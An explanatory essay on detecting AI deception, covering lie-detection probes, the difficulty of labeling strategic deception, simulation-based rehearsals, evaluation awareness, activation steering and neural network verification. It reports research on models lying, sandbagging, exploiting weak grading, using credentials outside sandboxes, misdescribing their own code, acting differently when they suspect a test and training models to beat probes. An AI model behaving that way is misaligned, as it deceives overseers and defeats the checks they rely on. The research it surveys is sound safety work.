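Each probe was perfect on its own kind of lie. An AUROC of 0.15 means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. An inspector who knew this could reverse the scores, but would need labeled examples of the new kind of lie to find out. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the new kind did not help. The experiment with varied styles used only instructed lies, so it doesn't show whether variety would help here.

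Natarajan and colleagues studied a similar step, from short factual statements to ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers that Gemma 2 9B wrote in response to fuller scenarios. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. The researchers also wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. Choosing the best of the resulting probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

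They made that choice after seeing how each probe performed, so 0.797 is an upper limit. To test whether they could match probes to types of lie in advance, they generated a separate dataset for each type. The matched probe was among the best three for 8 of the 16 types and beat the standard probe for 12. To get the larger gain, an engineer would have to know what type of deception to expect.

In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variance in performance, while the layer explained 2.7 percent and the set of facts 2.5 percent. Inspectors therefore make the most important choice before they have seen a relevant lie. The activations contained the necessary information, since probes trained on part of a dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest for nine of the ten datasets. The standard examples had caused the probe to use the wrong part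 of that information.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to find the right part of a model's activations to probe without using examples from the new setting. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B playing deceptive roles, then tested them on two harder cases. The probes had an AUROC of 0.706 when the model traded on an insider tip and reported to its manager, and 0.606 when it deliberately did badly on a test, which is called sandbagging.

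The researchers then broke the training activations down into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Using labeled examples from the new setting, they searched the first 100 components for a small set that transferred well. Probes limited to about 14 components reached 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging. They also chose components without the new labels, by showing a language model the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and asking how well the contrast was likely to carry over. Probes limited to the 19 best-rated components reached 0.881 and 0.662, which closed 78 percent of the gap on insider trading but only 25 percent on sandbagging. An inspector could use this method before any betrayal had happened, but would not know which of those two results to expect.

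Probes for some concepts transfer more easily to new settings. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations that could lead to serious harm. They trained the probes on synthetic messages and tested them on outside datasets such as medical records and conversations about mental health. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models that read the same text, using roughly a millionth of the computation. This probably worked because a conversation's stakes are usually visible in its words, which also lets people check the labels by reading. Still, at a 1 percent false alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43 percent of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55 percent for the best language model. As few as 32 labeled samples from the new setting improved the probes,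 but the engineer has no labeled samples from her setting.

### When a lie and the truth use the same words

The statements about blue whales are off-policy data, meaning text that the model did not write itself. Al Zami and colleagues cite work by Kirch and colleagues (2026) showing that probes trained on such data perform worse. Inspectors trying to detect an unprecedented betrayal have little choice but to use it, because if the agent has never betrayed anyone, they must write a betrayal for it. An agent that is continuing somebody else's words may not do the planning it would do if it chose to lie.

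Al Zami and colleagues used a benchmark of lies that four open models had produced. They built one of their detectors, a persona direction, by averaging a model's activations while it played deceptive characters and subtracting the average for honest characters. On three of the four models, this detector ranked the lies better than probes trained on a single dataset did.

In the hardest dataset, models claim not to know the answers to dangerous questions that they can answer. When the researchers compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer," every persona direction on Llama did about as well as a random direction. The directions' earlier success on this dataset had come largely from the wording of the denials.

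The researchers then built a second detector by writing the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, so the two groups differed mainly in whether the denial was true. This detector separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. The engineer also has to tell a lie from an identically worded honest statement, because a loyal agent and a disloyal one would both promise to discharge the battery. At thresholds that flagged 1 percent of honest answers in each dataset, none of six detectors caught more than 47 percent of the lies on any model.

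The eastern company could also train its agent to avoid detection. Kumar describes work by Gupta and Jenner (2025), who rewarded models for deceptive answers that scored low on a probe, until the probe did no better than chance. They tested only the probe they had trained against, so a new one might still work. The engineer would therefore do better to bring her own probe than to rely on one the company already had.

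### Cases that nobody can label with confidence

All these error rates depend on labels marking which answers are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has suitable labels for the cases that matter most. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give somebody a false belief to bring about some outcome. To measure how often a detector catches it, inspectors need examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honest. These labels depend on what the system believes and wants, and researchers cannot reliably establish either.

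One obstacle is distinguishing planned deception from learned habit. A dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. Researchers can sometimes tell the two apart by changing the audience, since a dog that keeps whining at an obviously skeptical owner is probably acting from habit. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the dog, so a detector that catches it might miss a system that plans to deceive.

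A model that says something false may also be playing a role rather than trying to deceive. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt in which it guards a secret facility and the President asks about a breach. It assured him that all the documents were secure, but it described its own ramrod posture, as if it were writing fiction. When asked who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the insider-trading test has the same weakness because the experimenters supply both the role and the goal, so the result does not show that the model came up with the intent to deceive.

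A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming this. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen, it stopped as soon as they said it could. In the first case Gemini may have believed it was Qwen, but a researcher who had recorded its usual answer about its identity would have labeled the new one a lie.

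These doubts are hard to resolve because people normally infer an agent's beliefs or goals from its actions by already knowing the other. For example, someone who knows what an animal wants can often work out what it believes by watching what it does. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and a chatbot acts only by producing more words. The battery agent is somewhat easier to study because inspectors can compare what it says about the battery with what it does to the battery.

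### Five ways around the labeling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds, and think that each is useful but none is enough.

Researchers could look for any statement a model knows to be false, as the lie benchmarks do, instead of intent. Such statements are easier to produce, and a strategic deceiver that lies outright would make them too. But researchers still have to know what the model believes, and role-play and reflexes make beliefs hard to identify, just as they do intent.

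Researchers could label examples as deceptive or honest using a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If the reasoning states a plan to deceive, the label is usually clear. But any deception the model does not write down gets labeled "honest," so a detector could score perfectly by recognizing talk of deception. Future systems may be able to deceive without writing down a plan, or may learn to leave the plan out of their reasoning.

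Researchers could train a model to have a known belief and then to lie about it. However, ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's behavior and may produce only an automatic response. Researchers can try to implant a belief by training the model on documents that present it as fact, but they must then check whether the model believes it, which is the original problem.

Researchers could study deception that arises without prompting, such as when coding agents cheat on tasks. Actions are firmer evidence than words, but these cases have more possible explanations, and today's models may not deceive strategically in them.

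Finally, they could hope that detectors trained on simple lies will also catch strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test this, though they do not claim it will fail, and similar hopes have often proved right in machine learning. A company would need such a test before pausing a valuable product over a detector's alarm. The engineer would need one before trusting a detector that raised no alarm, because without it she has no false pass rate to put into her calculation.

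They also suggest a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled players play a game in which lying sometimes pays off, and only one of them gets the detector. If that player wins well over half the games, the detector is useful. It might be relying on some feature of the game, such as which role a player has, so researchers would have to try it on related games. They also couldn't tell from the win rate how often the detector misses a particular kind of liar.

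Cooney and colleagues respond most directly to the argument. They looked at seven families of model organisms (models trained to have a known flaw) and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. So they trained 13 of their own whose beliefs show up in the chain of thought. One of these has learned that its user is a woman. It writes in its reasoning that it knows this and should deny it, then tells the user it has no information about her gender. It also uses feminine French grammar when translating for her, which is some evidence of a real belief and not just a trained denial.

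The detectors did well on lies induced by prompts, and better on more capable models. Three of them, two probes and a classifier based on a model's answer probabilities, had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest, so 0.5 is chance. The same three scored only 0.50 to 0.65 on the 13 organisms. The best of them there was a probe that reads the model's activations after someone asks it whether it lied. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the researchers had chosen organisms whose reasoning revealed that they were lying.

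Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that any such test is circular. Researchers can prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says only by catching the lie in at least one setting, so the test cases include only detectable lies. The measured error rates may therefore be too low for an agent whose lies cannot be detected in any setting.

### How reliable detection could become

In a 2025 essay on the urgency of interpretability, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to a brain scan for AI models and hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most of their problems. The usual argument is that a clever, deceptive model can imitate good behavior but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that people who understood a model's workings could in principle deduce what it would do in situations they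 cannot test.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once held a similar view but argued against it in 2025. He agreed that behavioral tests cannot rule out a sophisticated deceiver, but thought people were not holding interpretability to the same standard. Networks pack many concepts into the same activations, the tools for separating them make errors, and people can rarely be very confident about any complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. Without a breakthrough, he expected neither internal nor behavioral methods to become highly reliable safeguards for systems far smarter than people. He still wanted both, because they may make different mistakes and even imperfect checks make deception riskier for an AI.

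Nanda's and Amodei's positions are closer than they first seemed. Nanda later amended his reply because Amodei had not explicitly claimed that interpretability was the only reliable path. He also said he could not predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. Consistent with his earlier view, Nanda, Smith and Chughtai wrote in a November 2025 paper that strategic deception should be identifiable in principle, and that a detector with any signal at all would be useful.

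The evidence on probes gives some support to both Amodei and Nanda. In Amodei's favor, activations often contain enough information to separate lies from honest answers almost perfectly, once someone has the right kind of examples. But inspectors lack those examples in exactly the cases that worry them, which supports Nanda. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could plausibly become one useful tool among many, but that using them to support confident claims about what a model believes is well out of reach for current methods.

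A single probe would need to come close to the strong hope to be enough for the engineer, but she could combine several weaker methods if their errors differ. McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe and a language model together detected high-stakes conversations better than either did alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. Suppose her probe catches 73.2 percent of lying agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. If she starts with a 0.9 probability of cooperation, she would need a second inspection that catches about 93 percent of the liars the probe missed and fails no cooperative agents.

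## Rehearsing the decision when the system may recognize a test

Lie detectors don't help the western engineer because nobody has recorded the battery agent lying about a regional collapse. She could try to create such a record tonight by having her inspectors run a copy of the agent, show it a collapse in which her power has already arrived, and watch whether it discharges the battery. If the copy does exactly what the agent will do, tomorrow's decision is no longer unprecedented.

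### What a faithful simulation is worth

Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn what it will do. They prove that if distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation allows stable outcomes that are better for both players. They also describe games in which the option to simulate leaves both players worse off.

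Distrust is the only obstacle to the engineer's deal. Suppose a simulation costs her 0.1, and the other payoffs are as before (R = 3, P = 1, S = −1000, and T = 5 for the agent's side). If she always simulated, the eastern company would gain nothing by supplying an agent that defects, but she would pay for simulations that never caught anything. In the stable outcome, she simulates half the time and otherwise sends the power unchecked. The agent defects with probability 0.1/1001, or about once in 10,000 deals. At that rate, simulating prevents an average loss of 0.1, which equals its cost. The agent averages 3 whether it cooperates or defects, since defecting earns it 5 when she doesn't check and 1 when she does. She averages about 2.9, compared with 1 if there is no deal.

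This works because the simulation reveals which choice the agent will make. If the agent draws fresh random numbers tomorrow, repeated simulations reveal only its probability of defecting. An eastern company that knew this could set that probability at the highest level she would accept, about 0.2 percent. She would still send her power, but the deal would be worth exactly 1 to her on average, the same as keeping the power.

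If she knows the agent's inputs in advance and the agent acts the same when the case is real, she can learn from a simulation what it will choose. An agent that can tell a rehearsal from the real night could earn 5 by cooperating only in the rehearsal, so it also escapes deterrence, as in Duclaux and colleagues' model of testing.

### Knowing tomorrow's inputs

The engineer cannot know tomorrow's sensor readings tonight, so her inspectors would have to simulate many versions of tomorrow. The results would be a sample, with the same reference-class problem as any other audit. They would still be much more relevant than the agent's ordinary record, because every simulated night can include a collapse, a partner who has already delivered, and no threat of retaliation. The engineer can also make some inputs predictable, for example by agreeing on the wording of tomorrow's request and having the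 eastern company freeze the agent's memory before the rehearsal.

The simulation also has to reproduce how the agent receives information and acts on it. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested six AI models on eleven laboratory and household tasks in which following an ordinary instruction would cause harm. In one, someone asks a robot to put away everything that needs to stay cold, but one item is a Salmonella culture and the fridge is only for reagents. Each model faced the tasks in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. The information that revealed the hazard was available in every setting.

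The models took the harmful action in 14 percent of chat episodes and 47 percent of episodes with the simulated arm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2 percent to 80 percent. The whole increase came from the three models with openly available weights, while the other three showed no measurable change. An engineer who asked the agent what it would do might therefore get a good prediction from one model and a useless one from another. The models had pointed out the hazard before acting in 73 percent of the unsafe episodes, so ignorance of it was usually not the reason.

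Inspectors can make a rehearsal more realistic by starting from recorded situations, as OpenAI does when it replays real conversations to forecast a new model's behavior. For tasks that use software tools, OpenAI has a separate language model imitate the tools' responses, based on a snapshot of the files and a record of the original session. It warns that inconsistencies in these responses can reveal the simulation, and that newer models are better at noticing them. A simulation that convinces one version of the battery agent might therefore fail to convince a later one.

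### What an audit measures if the agent can tell

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that its situation is a test. To see how it distorts an audit, let q be the share of rehearsals in which the agent believes that someone is testing it, and r the probability that it believes this on the real night. Let d₁ be its probability of defecting when it believes it is in a test, and d₀ its probability of defecting when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, then

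audit rate = q × d₁ + (1 − q) × d₀

real rate = r × d₁ + (1 − r) × d₀

Suppose the agent never defects when it believes it is being tested and defects 40 percent of the time otherwise. The table shows what 1,500 rehearsals would reveal.

| Share of rehearsals recognized | Defection rate in the audit | Expected defections in 1,500 rehearsals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 600 |
| 90% | 4% | 60 |
| 99.9% | 0.04% | 0.6 |
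| All | 0 | 0 |

If the agent never mistakes the real night for a test, it defects with 40 percent probability in every row. In the last row, the audit measures only d₁, and a million more rehearsals would give the same result. In the third row, there is a 55 percent chance that the agent defects in none of the 1,500 rehearsals.

An agent can hide a defection rate this high only if it recognizes nearly every rehearsal, so it helps to rehearse many times. An agent that mistakes one rehearsal in a hundred for the real decision, and defects whenever it does, has a 63 percent chance of defecting at least once in 100 rehearsals. But only the unrecognized rehearsals provide evidence about d₀. If the agent recognizes 90 percent of rehearsals, 1,500 clean ones include about 150 that it did not recognize, which bound d₀ at 2 percent. Lowering the bound to the 0.2 percent the engineer needs would take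 15,000 clean rehearsals.

Subtracting one formula from the other gives the error in the audit:

real rate − audit rate = (q − r) × (d₀ − d₁)

The error is zero if the agent is equally likely to suspect a test in both settings, or if its suspicion makes no difference to what it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls the second property evaluation invariance. Anthropic also states this as an aim for its Claude models, which may say that they suspect a test but should behave as if the consequences could be real. An inspector therefore doesn't need an agent that is bad at recognizing tests, which matters because agents are getting better at recognizing them.

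The formula is a simplification, because an agent can be partly convinced that it is in a rehearsal, and because the few rehearsals it fails to recognize may differ from the others in ways that also affect its choice.

### Why the real night might look like a test

The agent may well suspect that the real night is a test. A storm worse than any on record, a partner who has just given up her spare power, and a sudden chance to keep everything without punishment sound like something a test designer made up. In early versions of Alt's benchmark, models that met a hazard right away often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless jobs before each hazardous one. The real storm may not come after routine work that would make the agent less suspicious.

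If the agent in the table has an even chance of mistaking the real night for a test, its probability of defecting falls from 40 to 20 percent. If it is certain to make that mistake, it will cooperate, just as it did in rehearsal. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes to exploit this by making real use resemble safety tests. The proposal is meant for a system that hides its aims, treats every situation as a possible test, and misbehaves only when it is sure the case is real. Developers who cannot make their tests look real enough might still keep such a system from ever being sure.

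The proposal is a short forum post that asks for comments and includes no experiment. It also assumes that a system behaves better when it suspects a test. An agent that thinks the blackout is imaginary might see no harm in keeping the charge. In that case d₁ is higher than d₀, and making the real night look like an exercise would increase the chance of betrayal.

### Evidence that points both ways

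The closest comparison between tests and real use is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. It compared the models' behavior in a test of whether agents respect warnings with behavior at similar moments in anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to the news site Infobae, all six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

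The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test. They did so in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of cases involving real programming work.

The models' success depended more on what they thought the test measured than on whether they recognized it as a test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which somebody plants malicious instructions in material the agent reads, it succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time. Presumably it mistook the warning for a planted instruction and ignored it, which would have been correct in a prompt injection test.

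Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Telling them only that they were in a test had no significant effect, but telling them the correct objective raised their success substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered it. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with Codex, in which the researchers matched the test cases to real ones only approximately, so some of the gap may mean that the test was harder. They tested only six models, so they can't say how general the pattern is.

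An audit that makes an agent look worse than it is could do the engineer considerable harm, but it wouldn't make her lose the grid. She still can't correct for the error with a fixed allowance, because the size of the error depends on what each model guesses. The test remains useful for choosing among agents, since OpenAI found that models with higher test scores also tended to do better in real use.

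Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, showed the more familiar pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested the model on a trap task, which offers a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

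This was a few days' work on one task, using a prompt change that peralice chose because it had been the most revealing in earlier experiments. In the post, peralice calls the results very tentative, and later gave it a milder title. The line added to the prompt also hints at what the test measures, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that an announcement alone has little effect.

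If the effect is real, 34 percent may underestimate the rate when the model suspects nothing. The trap was obvious, so the model may have recognized it in some of the runs that lacked the line. If it did so in half of them, and recognition had the same effect as the line, the rate in the other half would be 61 percent. Other results in the post are consistent with the model recognizing traps in particular. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10 percent of runs across a set of trap tasks, against about 30 percent for the next most honest model. But it exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task not designed as a trap, and it sometimes misdescribed the numbers in its own code. peralice judged that it lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 does.

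According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer restrictions on work in cybersecurity and biology. To examine Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools go through the transcript of each automated audit. A judge then scored, from 1 to 10, how far the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect this belief to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

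cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about what those choices were. A belief that shapes 43 percent of transcripts could make the model safer in all of them, more reckless in all of them, or some mixture, and each possibility calls for a different adjustment to the audit. In terms of the formula, Anthropic reported something close to q but gave no estimate of d₀ − d₁. cheema also finds the wording of the system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, too unclear to settle how common the awareness is.

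The missing figure matters for interpreting one of Mythos 5.2's best results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. The lower rate may reflect better behavior or a greater ability to recognize this sort of test.

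A rough calculation suggests that recognition at the measured level doesn't explain most of the drop. If awareness also shaped 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios, and the model never broke out in those, its rate in the remaining 57 percent would be about 5.4 percent. For the rate without awareness to be 21 percent, awareness would have had to shape about 85 percent of the scenarios. The calculation assumes that the remaining scenarios were otherwise similar. It also assumes that Anthropic's pipeline catches nearly all of the awareness, which is much less certain. Anthropic says that the model's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its behavior in real settings harder to predict.

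The evidence from open models is broader but concerns weaker systems. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) first asked 37 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to sort conversation transcripts into tests and real use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, against 0.819 for people, and 13 of the 37 did no better than chance. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, improved the score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

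Some of this ability came only from recognizing the prompt's format. When the researchers used prompts in which real requests sometimes looked like benchmark questions and test questions sometimes like casual chat, the best AUROC fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well fell to chance.

Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 of the models harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0 percent of the plain requests, 13.2 percent of those that said a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 percent of those that said the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical made almost no difference on average, but it raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one mid-sized model. Only 21 of 140 combinations of model and introduction showed a statistically significant effect.

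Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores overstate how safely models behave in real use, but these averages don't support that as a general rule. The models were slightly more careful when told the case was real than when told a grader was watching. We can't infer the sign of d₀ − d₁ for a new agent from this study, and the sign differs between Hsu and Arnesen's models and Fable 5.2.

### Recognition that a model keeps to itself

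Most measurements count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Someone tracking only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness was declining.

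Training may be part of the cause. The forum overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that Anthropic accidentally trained two models, Mythos and Opus 4.7, in a way that put pressure on their written reasoning. This may have taught them to produce reasoning that looks good to a monitor. Asking a model afterwards whether it suspected a test doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the question suggests that it was one, and the answer doesn't show what the model believed while it was working.

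Inspectors could look in the model's activations for a belief that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of short prompts, in which one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. In six open models, the probe separated users' messages from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign that the model was aware of a test, and the correlation between the probe's score and what the model wrote stayed below 0.19. The models may be concealing a belief, or the probe may be picking up something else, such as the format of benchmark questions.

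To find out which, researchers would need to know, for each prompt, whether the model recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model organism to supply that information. They generated 164,470 documents about a fictional family of models that add a special symbol to their answers whenever they believe they are in a test, and trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on them. They then trained it to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning while still producing the symbol in its answer. Someone who knows what the symbol means can read the belief from the answer, but the reasoning reveals little about it.

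The symbol appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to a standard set of exam questions and in 14.8 percent of answers to real users' messages. The researchers then tried to predict it from activations recorded before the model produced it. They used ten linear probes, 22 readings from a tool that translates activations into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None was consistently better than chance.

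The test was easy in that the organism relied on obvious cues, but hard in that the researchers had built every method on the original model, so none of them included information about what the symbol meant. The organism also mostly recognizes exams. It produced the symbol in only 5.0 percent of answers to one set of harmful requests, and in 0.2 percent of cases in a test of whether agents act against their operators, which is much closer to the engineer's rehearsal. The result therefore shows that these tools can miss a simple kind of recognition, but it is uncertain how they would do with an agent that suspects a staged emergency.

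### Changing the belief from inside

If inspectors can't tell whether the agent believes it is in a test, they can try to change the belief and see whether the agent's behavior changes too. The usual method is steering, which means adding something to a network's activations while it runs. Heidari and colleagues subtract the activations for "You are talking to an AI evaluator" from those for "You are talking to a real user," average the differences over their 16 pairs, and scale the result to a length of 1. Call this direction v. At a chosen layer they replace each activation h with

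h + α × m × v

where m is the typical size of the activations and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model toward "real user," and a negative one toward "evaluator."

In a rehearsal, inspectors would steer the agent toward "real user," which lowers q in the formula, and count defections again. If the agent in the table recognized every rehearsal, and steering removed its belief that it was being tested in only 1 percent of them, the audit would find about six defections in 1,500 rehearsals instead of none. Steering therefore doesn't have to work every time to expose an agent like this one. Inspectors can also steer toward "evaluator," and if the agent then behaves much better, its behavior depends on the belief.

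Researchers have validated the method on a model whose behavior in real use they already knew. Donnelly and colleagues describe an earlier model organism that Tim Hua and colleagues trained to write code in one style during tests and another in real use. Steering it toward real use reduced the test behavior. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in its own models, Claude Mythos Preview behaved slightly worse, and deception rose more in Opus 4.7 than it had in earlier models.

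Results on other models are less consistent. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which steering changed safety-related behavior by different amounts and in different directions across models, and another in which adding or deleting remarks about a test in a model's reasoning had at most small effects on its answers. Nayan and colleagues found that steering affected three kinds of task while steering in random directions did not, which is a useful control because any strong enough steering can disrupt a network. Heidari and colleagues found that steering toward "evaluator" made models mention tests more often, but one model returned empty answers at some strengths. If an agent defected only under steering nearly that strong, an inspector couldn't easily tell whether the steering had revealed a hidden disposition or broken the network.

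A clean result is harder to interpret than a bad one. Suppose inspectors push the agent toward "real user" in 1,500 rehearsals and it never defects. Either the belief that it is being tested makes no difference, or the push failed to remove that belief. If the agent recognizes every rehearsal and the push removes the belief in a share s of them, the engineer needs 1,500/s clean rehearsals for her bound of 0.2 percent. If s is 10 percent, she needs 15,000, which computers can run. But to measure s, the inspectors need a reliable way to detect the belief, and the model organism suggests they don't have one.

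The push may also replace the old belief with the wrong one. An agent that thinks it is talking to a real user may believe it is managing the battery on an ordinary day. The western engineer needs to know what the agent does when it believes that a real collapse has happened, her power has arrived, and nobody can retaliate. Hsu and Arnesen's results also suggest that a single direction for "test" doesn't capture what the agent thinks the test is measuring, which made most of the difference in their experiments.

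The eastern company could also steer the agent the same way on the real night as in the rehearsals. If the steering toward "evaluator" were strong enough to fix the agent's belief in both, q and r would be equal and the audit's error would disappear, whatever the agent would do without steering. This requires the company's cooperation, and the agent might handle a real emergency as if nothing were at stake, though the rehearsals should reveal that. The steering would also have to keep working through a night of evidence that the storm is real, which the 16 short pairs of prompts were not built to test.

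## Proofs that cover inputs nobody has tested

An agent that recognizes tests can behave well in all of them, but this doesn't help it against a proof, which works from the agent's weights and doesn't require running it. The proof covers every input in its set, including those the agent wouldn't take for tests and those an audit would rarely present.

### Working out a bound

Suppose an artificial neuron computes y = max(0, 2a − b), where a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1, and is safe as long as y stays below 3. Nobody can test every pair of inputs, since there are infinitely many, but three steps prove that the neuron is safe. First, 2a lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting b lowers that by at most 1 and never raises it, so 2a − b lies between −1 and 2. Taking the maximum with 0 replaces any negative result with 0, so y lies between 0 and 2 for every pair, which is below 3. A single pair,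 a = 1 and b = 0, disproves the claim that y stays below 1.5, because it gives y = 2.

Programs called verifiers do the same for whole networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the simplest method, which passes ranges from layer to layer. To find a neuron's highest possible value, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by the highest value its input can take and each negative weight by the lowest, then adds the products. To find the lowest possible value, it swaps the highest and lowest inputs. The resulting ranges become the inputs to the next layer.

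The ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. In an example from the same paper, two inputs a and b lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes a + b, a second computes a − b, and a third adds the two results. The third neuron's output is 2a, which always lies between −2 and 2. But the verifier tracks only that each of the first two neurons lies between −2 and 2, not that they can't both reach 2 for the same input, so it computes a range of −4 to 4 for the output. It therefore can't prove that the output stays below 3, although it does.

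This slack multiplies from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared a sharper method with a version that used plain ranges for some of the intermediate steps. The two methods gave almost identical bounds on networks with two layers of 256 neurons, but the bounds differed by 2 to 6 at four layers and by more than 700 at six.

The sharper method writes each neuron's bounds as a formula in the original inputs, so the verifier keeps track of the fact that a + b and a − b both depend on a. It still has to replace each bend in the network with straight lines. If x lies between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never rises above the line ½(x + 1). At x = 0 the line gives 0.5 but the true value is 0, and errors like this also build up with depth. A verifier can remove them by splitting the problem into two cases, x positive and x negative, and bounding each separately. The number of cases can double with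 every neuron it splits. Verification is NP-complete for networks made of such neurons, so no known method is fast on every network.

A verifier that doesn't split the problem into smaller cases returns "unknown" when its bounds are too loose to prove the property. If its code is correct, it never passes a network that lacks the property. Any mistake the engineer made by relying on it would at least be to keep her power.

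### What verifiers have proved so far

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table lists some of the tasks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs the proof must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | Ranges of five numbers describing the aircraft |
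| Safety certificates for simple controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within stated limits, described by 2 to 6 numbers |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One image, with each color value shifted by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | One image, with anything from one pixel value to all 150,528 changed |

The tasks that cover every input a system could meet involve only tiny networks. For larger networks, the tasks cover only a small neighborhood around a single known input. To make the vision transformers manageable at all, their designers kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component with a simpler one.

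The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Verifiers also contain bugs. The judges counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from the program that finished fourth. Many verifiers also reason about exact numbers, whereas computers round, so a result very close to the limit can change with the software that runs the network. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

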